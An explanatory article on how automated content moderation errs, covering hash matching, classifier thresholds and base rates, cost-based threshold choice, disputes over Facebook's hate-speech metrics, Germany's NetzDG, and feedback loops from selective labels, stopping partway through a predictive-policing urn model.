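# Feedback loops in AI content moderation: why automated systems remove too much, remove too little, or misroute posts

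## How does automated moderation work, and what counts as an error?

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against its rules and acting on posts that break them. The platform may delete a post, cover it with a warning screen, show it to fewer people or restrict the account behind it. Large platforms cannot do this with people alone. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter. Meta, which owns both services, removed less than 1% of it. Meta's *How technology detects violations* explains that most removals happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the post.

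Moderation software working at this scale removes some posts that the rules allow and leaves up some that they forbid. Changing a setting stops some of these errors immediately, but others may last because the system's past decisions supply the data for its next ones.

### From upload to appeal

When a user uploads a picture with a caption, the moderation process described by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, begins before anyone else can see the picture. Software compares the picture with a database of material already known to break the rules and blocks publication if it finds a match.

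Such a database, called a matching bank, stores a hash of each picture instead of the picture itself. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and hashes are much quicker to compare than images. *Common Automation Models*, part of a practitioners' guide from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes two kinds. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual hashes are similar for similar pictures, so they also catch resized copies, but an attacker can more easily craft a harmless file that matches a banned one. Neither kind accounts for context, such as whether a human rights group posted a video to document a war crime or a terrorist group posted the same video to boast of it.

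At Meta, human reviewers choose what goes into the banks. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a mistake in this process in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of policemen beating a man, drawn to resemble the national police crest. A reviewer later added the image by mistake to a bank meant for criminal organisations, although Meta's procedure for that bank required two reviewers to agree. In January 2022, Meta's system matched the cartoon to the bank and deleted it. Banks can therefore affect old posts as well as new ones. Meta can also set a bank to add a warning screen, or to leave an image up because reviewers have found it harmless.

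If the picture matches nothing, it goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule, usually from 0 to 1. The platform sets a threshold above which the system acts, and often sets two. In an example from TSPA, the system automatically removes anything above 0.99, sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer, and does nothing about the rest. TikTok describes a similar arrangement for videos, with automatic removal only where confidence is high. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a different system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to reviewers (Meta, 2022). Because prediction and enforcement are separate, a platform can remove far more or far fewer posts without retraining the model.

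A post in the middle band joins a queue. Meta tries to match it with reviewers who have the right language and subject knowledge, and they can pass hard cases to specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Software also ranks the waiting posts, giving the most weight to possible offline harm and likely reach, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Routing is the choice of whether a case gets human review, in which queue, how soon and by whom. Staff numbers limit how wide the middle band can be. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023), in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, drew on interviews with platforms and software vendors for Ofcom. They point out that a company could claim a perfect moderation rate by widening its "unsure" band during training, but in practice it would not have enough moderators to clear the queue.

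Below the band, the picture stays up until somebody reports it. YouTube says human reviewers look at the videos that users flag, whereas Meta lets its technology settle some reports without a person.

Removal may also bring a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards restrictions on the account. On Facebook, the first strike usually brings only a warning. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists limits on particular features from the second strike, a one-day ban on posting at the seventh, and a 30-day ban at the tenth. Further violations can lead to the loss of the account. Strikes expire after a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*, and some violations carry none. YouTube closes a channel sooner, after three strikes in 90 days. Users may have trouble finding out how close they are to a restriction. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) noted that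 one Meta page puts the 30-day ban at five strikes and another at ten.

The last stage is appeal. If the user wins, Meta restores the post and cancels the strike. But Meta can also get the appeal wrong. When the Colombian user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, and later admitted that both decisions were mistaken. Meta has since begun to hand more of the process to newer AI systems. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual change in which users can still report and appeal, and people still make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account.

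### Errors against the platform's own rules

Over-enforcement means removing or penalising content or accounts that do not break the rules. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes an Instagram post from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer. A classifier trained to find nudity removed it, even though Meta's rules allow uncovered nipples for medical and educational purposes and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta then improved its detection of text inside images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human review that the system would previously have deleted. The figure does not show how many of those posts followed the rules.

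Under-enforcement is the opposite error, in which a platform leaves up content or accounts that break its rules. The same paper describes a Polish post with a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and a caption about curtains "that hang themselves". The post broke Meta's rules, but Meta's automated systems missed the coded reference to suicide and the post stayed up.

A routing error is a mistake in the path a case takes, even if nobody has yet made a wrong decision about the content. A post may wait too long, reach a reviewer who cannot read its language, or never reach a reviewer at all. The 2026 account-ban decision involved two Instagram posts that put a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist had to complain through employees she knew, and the first escalated review led only to the removal of a different, insulting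 post. The second review found the threats. The routing failure led to under-enforcement in this case, but in others bad routing only wastes reviewers' time on harmless posts.

All of these are errors against the platform's own rules. Whether the rules are good is a separate question, and the Oversight Board treats it separately in its rulings. It tested the removal of the Colombian cartoon against Meta's content policies, then the company's stated values, then human rights standards. The removal failed all three tests, but a removal can pass one and fail another. If Meta had banned every drawing of police violence, deleting the cartoon would have correctly enforced a bad rule. In the Polish case, the Board found fault with the enforcement, not the policy, so rewriting the policy would not have fixed the problem.

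Before an error can be counted, somebody has to decide what the rules require of a particular post. Winder and colleagues put "true" in quotation marks when they write about measuring a model's performance, because moderators' decisions "are still opinions". Any published error rate is therefore a rate of disagreement with the people who checked the sample.

### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

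Because rule-breaking posts are rare, a classifier that wrongly flags only a small share of innocent posts can still flag more innocent posts than rule-breaking ones. Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 posts break a rule. A classifier flags 800 of them, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 innocent posts, or 999. If the platform removes everything flagged, more than half of the removed posts are innocent.

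- Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent posts that the system wrongly flagged: 999 out of 999,000, or 0.1%.
- Precision is the share of removals that were correct: 800 out of 1,799, or about 44%.
- Accuracy is the share of all posts, removed or not, that the system got right: 998,801 out of 1,000,000, or about 99.9%.

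So more than half of the posts this classifier removes are removed by mistake, even though it is right about 99.9% of posts overall. Accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here, because a system that removed nothing would score 99.90%, slightly better than this classifier's 99.88%. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, warns that a platform could call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several measures.

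The general relation is short. Write b for the share of posts that break the rule (the base rate), r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With the figures above, precision is 0.0008 / 0.001799, or 44%. If the classifier stays the same and only the base rate changes, precision rises to 89% when one post in 100 breaks the rule and falls to about 7% when one in 10,000 does. The same model at the same threshold can therefore be reliable during a wave of spam but wrong about most of the posts it flags in a quiet week. It can also be reliable for a common offence but poor for a rare one.

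Meta's figures follow this pattern, though they are much better than 44%. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, yet about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both figures are true because Meta removed such a small share of all content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These are averages estimated from samples, and Kayyali thinks the mistakes are highly unlikely to fall evenly on all users.

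Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The first and last rows below show invented but plausible figures for the same million posts.

| Threshold | Rule-breaking posts caught | Rule-breaking posts missed | Innocent posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 500 | 500 | 100 | 83% | 50% |
| As above | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% | 80% |
| Lower | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% | 95% |

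As the threshold falls, the system flags more innocent posts for each additional violation it catches. Going from the top row to the middle one catches 300 more violations and flags 899 more innocent posts, about three for each violation. Going from the middle row to the bottom catches another 150 violations and flags another 8,991 innocent posts, about sixty for each. Flagging sixty innocent posts may be reasonable to stop a credible death threat and absurd to stop a rude word, so whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on the objective the platform has chosen.

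Human review reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. If reviewers check every flagged post and always judge correctly, no innocent post is removed, but at the lower threshold they must read 10,940 posts to find 950 violations. Mistaken flags then add to reviewers' workload instead of causing wrongful removals, and decisions are delayed when there are more flagged posts than the staff can handle.

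A badly set threshold causes a steady stream of errors, which stops when the threshold is corrected. Software faults can behave the same way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. Both kinds of error can occur without a feedback loop.

Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that were of rule-breaking content, so it counts views, whereas recall and precision count posts. In the middle row, suppose the system removes flagged posts before anyone sees them and each remaining post gets 100 views. The 200 missed posts then account for 20,000 of about 100 million views, a prevalence of 0.02%. If one of them goes viral and gets a million views, prevalence rises to about 1%, while recall stays at 80%. Facebook (2019) listed late detection and slow review among the reasons why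 people see harmful posts, alongside wrong decisions and posts that nobody detects. A slow review queue therefore raises prevalence even if every decision is eventually right.

According to *Prevalence*, Meta estimates how often people view violating content by labelling a sample of views. In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content made up an estimated 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook, or about 20 in every 10,000. The estimate depends on how reviewers label the sample. When the estimated prevalence of nudity and some other violations rose in the third quarter of 2025, Meta attributed the rise largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected their labelling.

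### Where the training labels come from

A classifier learns from examples that already have an answer, or label. Reviewers are the most dependable source of labels because they know the rules best, and Meta's technology learns from their decisions as they make them. User reports are cheaper but less reliable. Many users misunderstand the rules, and some report innocent people to harass them. TSPA mentions scammers who mass-reported Instagram accounts on false grounds, hoping to take over the usernames and sell them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) found that even confirmed user reports correlate only weakly with prevalence, or how much violating content people see. Appeals can correct the first decision, but authors appeal only when their posts are removed, so their appeals reveal wrongful removals but not violations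 the system missed.

None of these sources covers all posts evenly. Winder and colleagues found that training data often comes from a filtered subset of posts in the live system, and that platforms ask people to label the posts their models are least sure about. A post with a low score that nobody reports will probably never be labeled unless the platform picks it for a random check. Some platforms also rely on an account's history, reasoning that users who have been moderated before are likely to need moderating again.

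A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions change the data or behaviour that shape its later decisions. TSPA gives the example of a biased classifier that scores one kind of post too high. Reviewers with the same bias then see more of these posts and confirm the scores. The next version of the classifier is trained on their labels and makes the same mistake with more confidence.

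## What are moderation systems optimised for?

A classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, but someone has to decide how high that estimate must be before the platform acts. In principle, a platform could estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does and calculate the threshold from those estimates. In practice, platforms also consider things that are easier to count, such as removals, views and money, and these can lead them to set a different threshold.

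### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule. Let c_FP be the cost of removing an innocent post (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of leaving up a post that breaks the rule (a false negative, or miss). If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Removal is cheaper when

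(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the platform should remove the post when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a platform treats a missed violation as nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, its threshold for removing a post is a 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, probability of a violation, so it removes some posts that are probably innocent. If the weights are reversed, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, and a post with an 85% chance of breaking the rules stays up. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general and compares it to refusing a large credit card payment that is probably genuine. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so doubling both doesn't change the threshold.

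The rule determines which of the three thresholds to use in the earlier example of a million posts. Moving from the highest threshold to the middle one flags another 1,199 posts, of which 25% are violations. Moving from the middle to the lowest flags another 9,141, of which 1.6% are violations. If a miss counts nine times as much as a wrongful removal, the platform should flag any group of posts in which more than 10% are violations, so it should use the middle threshold. With the weights reversed, even the highest threshold is too low. It catches 500 violations, which count for 500, but the 100 wrongful removals outweigh them by counting for 900, so the platform would do better to remove nothing.

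*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) found the same limit. It assumed that flagging an honest edit is worse than missing vandalism, and tried setting the cost of a wrong flag from 1 to 50 times as high as the cost of a miss. Above 30 times, the best threshold on the validation set (examples held back for tuning) was 1, and the classifier was no longer useful for telling honest edits from vandalism.

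The formula also assumes that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation, which may be badly wrong. Developers often train a classifier on a mixture with a far higher share of rule-breaking posts than the platform has. Elkan shows how to correct the probability for a different base rate. If half the training examples broke the rule but only one live post in 1,000 does, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%. A platform that treated the score as a 90% probability would expect to remove one innocent post for every nine violations at that score, but would actually remove about 111 innocent posts for every violation.

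### Removals, views and reviewers' time

Removals are easy to count, and a large number makes a platform look diligent. But the total includes wrongful removals as well as correct ones, so a platform that pursues only that number has an incentive to keep lowering its threshold. In the example above, the lowest threshold produces 10,940 removals instead of 1,799, a sixfold rise for 150 more violations caught. The total can also rise because spammers post more. According to *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a report by the American think tank The Future of Free Speech, Google removed more than 853 million YouTube comments in the first quarter of 2023. We can't tell from that number alone how many of those comments broke a rule, or how many rule-breaking comments stayed up.

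Prevalence is based on views rather than posts. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) describes minimising views of rule-breaking content as a typical objective for moderation systems. Since nobody knows in advance which posts break the rules, the paper uses predicted violating views, which are a post's expected views multiplied by its probability of breaking a rule. A post with a 30% chance of a violation and 100,000 expected views counts for 30,000, while one with a 95% chance and 200 expected views counts for 190. This weighting suits material that does harm by spreading, but it is much less suitable for a threat, which may do its harm with only one reader. The objective therefore favours acting on popular posts and neglecting obscure ones. Because it doesn't count wrongful removals, it also encourages over-enforcement on widely viewed posts.

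Cutting human review to save money can make a platform remove more posts or leave more up, depending on which error it weights more heavily. Suppose a review costs c_R and the reviewer always judges correctly. Review is worthwhile when c_R is lower than both the expected loss from removing the post unseen and the expected loss from leaving it up unseen. If a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 1, a missed violation counts as 9 and a review costs 0.45, the platform should send reviewers the posts whose probability of breaking the rules is between 0.05 and 0.55. If the cost of a review doubles to 0.9, review is no longer worthwhile for any post, and software removes the posts between 0.1 and 0.55 that reviewers used to check. If the two losses are swapped, reviewers check posts between 0.45 and 0.95 at the original price, but at the doubled price those between 0.45 and 0.9 stay up unchecked.

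Engineers usually set a minimum standard of quality before they try to cut costs. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) proposes that automated decisions should be at least as precise as human ones, and then chooses thresholds that maximise recall, so that fewer posts need manual review. But if one in ten of the human reviewers' removals is wrong, software that meets this standard may also get one in ten wrong, and it removes many more posts. *TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) borrows a method from civil litigation, where lawyers need to find nearly all the relevant documents without reading every file. Reviewers' labels train a model, which helps choose what they read next. On two public data sets, the method cut moderation costs by 20% to 55%. These savings need not mean more errors, because the method aims for high recall from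 the start.

Platforms can also save money by setting speed targets and quotas for reviewers. A reviewer without time to read the context will probably give whichever answer is quickest. Haste then leads to over-enforcement if the quickest answer is to confirm the classifier's flag, and to under-enforcement if it is to close the case. The evidence for this is thin. *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany* (Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving moderators legal training and enough time to make informed decisions. The study found errors in both directions on one platform, but it attributes them to how the platform interpreted the law and did not show that haste caused them.

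### Facebook's proactive rate, 2017 to 2021

Proactive rate is the share of actioned content that the platform found before any user reported it. It compares two ways of finding posts, so posts that nobody found do not affect it. For several years, it was Facebook's best-known evidence that its software could deal with hate speech.

Facebook's first figure, for the last quarter of 2017, was 23.6%, meaning that users had reported most of the hate speech it removed. By November 2020 the rate was about 95%, according to *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, a post by Kantor, a Facebook product manager. Kantor credited advances in AI, which he said had let Facebook remove more hate speech and find more of it before anyone reported it. The post also gave Facebook's first estimate of the prevalence of hate speech, 0.10% to 0.11% of views.

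In October 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents that made the software look much weaker. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* carried the opening of the article. In mid-2019, a senior engineer had estimated that the software deleted posts accounting for only 2% of hate speech views. He thought it would be very hard to exceed 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5%. It also estimated that the systems removed 0.6% of the content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

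The Journal also reported that in 2019 Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech, and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made the company more dependent on software and made the software's published results look better. Saving money may have been a motive, since human reviewers were costing $2 million a week that year. ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* noted that Facebook's reply did not address the claim that cost was the reason.

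The arithmetic is simple. The figures below are invented, and each row starts with 1,000 posts that break the rule.

| Situation | Removed after software found them | Removed after users reported them | Proactive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 300 | 25% | 40% |
| Software improves | 600 | 32 | 95% | 63% |
| Platform stops reviewing most reports | 100 | 5 | 95% | 11% |

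In the last row, the software has not improved, but the platform has stopped making most of the removals that users prompted. Its proactive rate therefore rises from 25% to 95%, while its recall falls from 40% to 11%. Anyone who saw only the proactive rate could not distinguish this platform from the one whose software greatly improved.

Facebook was probably somewhere between the two. It says it was removing more hate speech. The reported cuts came in 2019, partway through the rise, so they explain at most part of it, and nobody outside the company can say how much.

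Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who disclosed internal documents, compared the two kinds of figure in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. She argued that Facebook had boasted of proactively removing over 90% of identified hate speech when it removed as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Just Security's *SEC Complaints* pointed out that the measures are hard to compare. Both figures can be true, because if software finds 40 of 1,000 hateful posts and users find one more, the proactive rate is 98% although 96% of the posts are still up. The 3% to 5% estimate was also based on views and counted only automated removals, whereas the proactive rate includes posts that software found and human reviewers then removed. The leaked figure is therefore not Facebook's overall recall, which was presumably higher.

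Facebook replied within hours with *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, by Rosen, its vice-president of integrity. He put the proactive rate at over 97% but conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to about 0.05% of views, was the better measure. He added that Facebook set a high bar for automatic removal to avoid deleting posts that described or condemned hate speech, and instead showed uncertain posts to fewer people. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021), a spokesman, Andy Stone, similarly said that the leaked percentages left out posts that Facebook had demoted.

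Rosen was right that prevalence is the better of the two measures. Hate speech that a platform misses raises prevalence no matter how the platform finds the posts it removes, so a platform cannot improve the figure by ignoring complaints. Demoting a post also benefits people who would otherwise have seen it. But his reply did not dispute the 3% to 5% estimate, and prevalence could not have refuted it, because hate speech can be a tiny share of what people see even if software removes very little of it.

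Prevalence has its own weaknesses as a target. Its denominator is all views, so if people watch twice as many cookery videos and the same amount of hate speech, prevalence roughly halves. It also doesn't count wrongful removals. In the example of a million posts, with 100 views for each post left up, moving from the middle threshold to the lowest cuts prevalence from 0.02% to 0.005% but raises the number of innocent posts removed from 999 to 9,990. Kantor had said that Facebook tried to keep prevalence low while minimising mistakes, but readers in 2021 needed a second number to check the claim about mistakes. Meta's recent reports provide one by estimating precision.

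### Advertising revenue

Platforms funded by advertising want to keep their users, and extreme posts can help them keep some. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) describes a simple model in which each user prefers a certain degree of extremeness. A platform that removes everything above some level loses users who like such posts and gains users who dislike them. It chooses the level that best serves its revenue, which may be more permissive than is good for society. In terms of the cost rule, the platform subtracts the advertising income from the cost of a miss, which raises the threshold for removal.

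Fear of losing advertisers could also lead a platform to remove too much, including harmless posts on awkward subjects. Rosen wrote that advertisers do not want hate on Facebook. There is also some evidence from Germany that stricter moderation attracts users. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) compared web traffic to platforms covered by a German moderation law with traffic to other platforms and in other countries. They estimate that the law increased the number of users on the covered platforms by 8.1%. They caution that this does not make moderation profitable, because reviewing complaints is expensive, and that toxic posts may hold the attention of existing users while putting off new ones.

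Revenue can also affect moderation before any post reaches a classifier. In another complaint, summarised by Just Security, Haugen alleged that Facebook's ranking system favoured posts that drew comments and reshares, and so encouraged divisive material. Internal teams projected that dropping this approach would cut misinformation by 30% to 50%, but the company declined to do so. If the allegation is right, the ranking system increased the amount of material that needed moderating. Revenue and moderation conflict more directly when the rule-breaker is a paying customer, such as a scam advertiser, because a platform may limit how much revenue it will give up to stop them.

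### Legal liability and Germany's NetzDG

A law can change the costs in the removal rule directly. Suppose both errors cost a platform 1, so that its threshold is 0.5. A law that adds an expected penalty of 8 for each miss lowers the threshold to 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. An equal penalty for each wrongful removal would raise it back to 9 / (9 + 9), or 0.5. Critics of laws against online hate worry about penalties for misses without matching penalties for wrongful removals.

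Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is the best-studied case. Lawmakers had reason to think platforms were removing too little. Bundesregierung (2020), the federal government's evaluation of the law, cites tests from 2016 and early 2017 in which YouTube deleted 90% of the criminal content that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Under NetzDG, networks with at least two million registered users in Germany had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within seven days. From January 2018, they risked fines of up to €50 million for failing to comply. The law set no fine for removing a lawful post, though the post's author could go to court.

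The incentive was weaker in practice than the maximum fine suggests. Fines for failing to delete applied only to "systemic failure", not to a single mistaken decision. As of September 2021, Andres and Slivko knew of only one fine that had become final, the €5 million Facebook paid for a faulty compliance report. The expected penalty for any one failure to delete a post was therefore tiny, although a cautious legal department may have treated it as larger.

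Early studies found no evidence that platforms were rushing to delete posts. The Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against online extremism, reported that the three largest platforms removed between 10.8% (Twitter) and 21.2% (Facebook) of the posts users complained about. It concluded that Germany's law had not produced a "take down, ask later" approach. The German government also saw no signs of over-removal, based on an average removal rate of about 20%.

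However, a low removal rate is weak evidence against over-removal. Suppose users report 1,000 posts and a platform removes 200. If 250 of the reported posts were illegal, all 200 removals may be correct, but if only 50 were, the platform removed at least 150 lawful posts. According to the Bundesregierung evaluation, the available data do not allow any judgement about the quality of the decisions. *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, an earlier analysis of the platforms' first reports, also found them too uninformative to guide further lawmaking. Platforms also seldom asked the people who wrote the posts for comment. In the second half of 2019, Twitter did so in 137 of the 2,502 cases it recorded as depending on disputed facts.

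It is also unclear what counts as over-removal. Platforms could check a reported post against their own rules first and consider German criminal law only if the post passed. In the government's view, removing a lawful post at the first stage was not automatically over-removal, because platforms may forbid more than the law does. *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung* (Liesching, Funke and colleagues, 2021) examined the opposing thesis that the law encouraged platforms to build over-removal into their own rules by drafting them too broadly, so that even correct enforcement removes too much.

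Researchers at The Future of Free Speech collected about 1.28 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden in the summer of 2023, and tracked which ones disappeared within two weeks. Lawyers assessed the deleted comments and found that, in Germany, 99.7% of those on Facebook and 98.9% of those on YouTube were legal. The researchers suggest that fear of NetzDG fines could explain the deletions.

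These figures do not establish that, because the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Platforms also delete a lot of spam, which is usually legal. In Sweden, 94.6% of deleted comments were lawful on both platforms. Germany had the highest deletion rate on YouTube, at 11.46%, but on Facebook its rate was 0.58%, compared with 1.19% in France and 0.46% in Sweden. More than half of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion, which is troubling if the platforms, rather than the commenters themselves, deleted them.

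Economists have measured NetzDG's effects on what people post. Andres and Slivko compared followers of far-right parties in Germany and Austria and found that the law reduced the number of hateful original tweets about migration and religion by about 10%. Tweets on other subjects did not change. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the toxicity of tweets about refugees fell by 19% among the users who had been most toxic before the law. They found no sign that users had begun to avoid controversial political subjects or talk more about censorship.

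That null result counts against a broad chilling effect, but it is weaker evidence about wrongful removal. The data contained only tweets that had survived, so any lawful tweet that Twitter deleted by mistake would be missing. Two of the same economists, Müller and Schwarz, later acknowledged in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025) that removing posts may distort online speech, and suggested using language models to soften hateful wording instead.

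There is also evidence that platforms continued to remove too little. In February 2020, the Counter Extremism Project notified YouTube, Facebook and Instagram of plainly illegal material, including symbols of banned organisations, and concluded from their responses that waiting for complaints was not enough. Wagner and colleagues had rare access to a platform's actual decisions, which a medium-sized German site with about 720,000 posts a month gave them on condition of anonymity. By their reading of the law, the site removed legal posts that it believed were illegal and also left illegal posts up. Fear of fines would explain the first mistake but not the second, so confusion about the law is the better explanation, at least at this site.

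## How do a system's decisions shape what it learns next?

A badly set threshold can cause errors for years without those errors feeding on themselves. For an error to reinforce itself, three things have to be true:

1. The system's decisions change the data it later learns from.
2. Those data change its later decisions.
3. The change makes the original error larger.

Without all three, a system may still be badly wrong, but its errors won't grow by themselves. Because of one wrong entry in its matching bank, Meta deleted the Colombian police cartoon and could have deleted every copy, but deleting copies does not add new pictures to the bank. Successful appeals do change the training data and then the model, but they normally reduce the error.

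Loops also differ in strength. Suppose biased training data make a system wrongly remove 2 posts in every 100, and each wrongful removal leads to k more after the next retraining. If e(t) is the error rate in round t, then

e(t + 1) = 2 + k × e(t)

If k is 0.5, the error rate rises from 2 to 3 to 3.5 and levels off at 4, which is 2 / (1 − k). If k is 1.2, it rises from 2 to 4.4 to 7.3 and keeps rising until something else stops it. If k is negative, because each mistake prompts corrections, the error rate settles below 2.

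### Labels that never arrive

A bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it makes the loan. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this problem selective labels. Past decisions prevent anyone from seeing the true outcome of some cases, so nobody can learn from those cases.

Moderation systems lose labels on both high-scoring and low-scoring posts. When software removes a post without review, nobody finds out if the removal was wrong unless the author appeals. A violation in a low-scoring post goes unnoticed unless someone reports it, and most posts get low scores and no reports. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer a month.

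For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), an audit of the social network Bluesky, researchers read 1,000 posts that the service had labelled as harmful or sensitive and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had labelled, a recall of about 22%. Harmful posts are rare, so the 22% probably rests on a small number of them. Still, anyone who checked only the labelled posts would have thought the service was doing well.

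Missing labels can make an accurate model inaccurate. Suppose 1,000 posts a month contain a coded insult, and 400 of them break the rules. The higher the model's estimate of the share that break the rules, the more of these posts score high enough for human review; in this example, the share reviewed is twice the estimate. Reviewers make no mistakes, but when the platform retrains the model, it labels every unreviewed post as following the rules.

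| | Model's estimate | Posts reviewed | Violations found | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 800 | 320 | 80 |
| After one retraining | 32% | 640 | 256 | 144 |
| After two | 25.6% | 512 | 205 | 195 |
| After three | 20.5% | 410 | 164 | 236 |

The number of missed violations nearly triples, although the insult is as common as ever. This loop passes all three parts of the test. But if the platform leaves unreviewed posts out of the training data, the first month's data contain 320 violations in 800 posts, or 40%, and the model stays accurate. The same labels are missing in both cases, so the error comes from using the model's own decisions in their place.

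The opposite problem arises when a platform treats every removal as correct unless the author wins an appeal. If it wrongly removes 300 posts and 30 of the authors appeal and win, the other 270 posts enter the training data labeled as violations.

Leaving out the unlabelled cases worked in the example because the reviewed posts were a fair sample of all posts with the insult. In practice, reviewed posts are usually the worst-looking ones. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that training only on the cases a system accepted can then move a model as far from its best setting as its limits allow. Their proof uses a model with a single setting, which can range from zero up to some limit. In lending terms, raising the setting increases the predicted chance of repayment for a small group (10% of applicants) and lowers it for a large group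 (the other 90%). Everyone would in fact repay, and with complete data the best setting is zero, which treats the groups equally. But if the lender starts even slightly above zero, it lends only to the small group, finds that they all repay, and raises the setting to its limit at the next retraining, even though the applicants have not changed.

More data of the same kind may not help. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, Valdrighi and colleagues found that adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of case it has too few of, but De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that such corrections often fail for selective labels. With a fixed threshold, they fail because posts below it are never reviewed, so the sample contains none to give extra weight to. Valdrighi and colleagues propose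 a more cautious training method, but it requires knowing how quickly outcomes change from one kind of case to another. This can't be learned from the accepted cases alone, so in one experiment they estimated it from a few applicants accepted at random.

### The urn model

Some police forces use software to decide where to send patrols, based on where they have recorded crime before. Officers discover crime only where they go, so the records partly reflect earlier patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the consequences with an urn, a standard device in probability theory.

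The urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day, somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back, and an officer visits the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The police therefore allocate visits in proportion to past discoveries, and they discover crimes only through visits. The goal is for each district's share of visits to match its share of crime.

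If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. Starting with more balls makes extreme splits less likely, but the average final share always equals the starting share. On average, then, bias in the old records neither fades nor grows. If those records put three-quarters of the crime in district A, the police will on average keep sending three-quarters of their patrols there, however long they collect data.

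Suppose a visit to A discovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B should get 52.4% of visits, but its share tends to 100% with probability 1, because its slightly higher discovery rate brings it more visits, which lead to more discoveries and so to still more visits.

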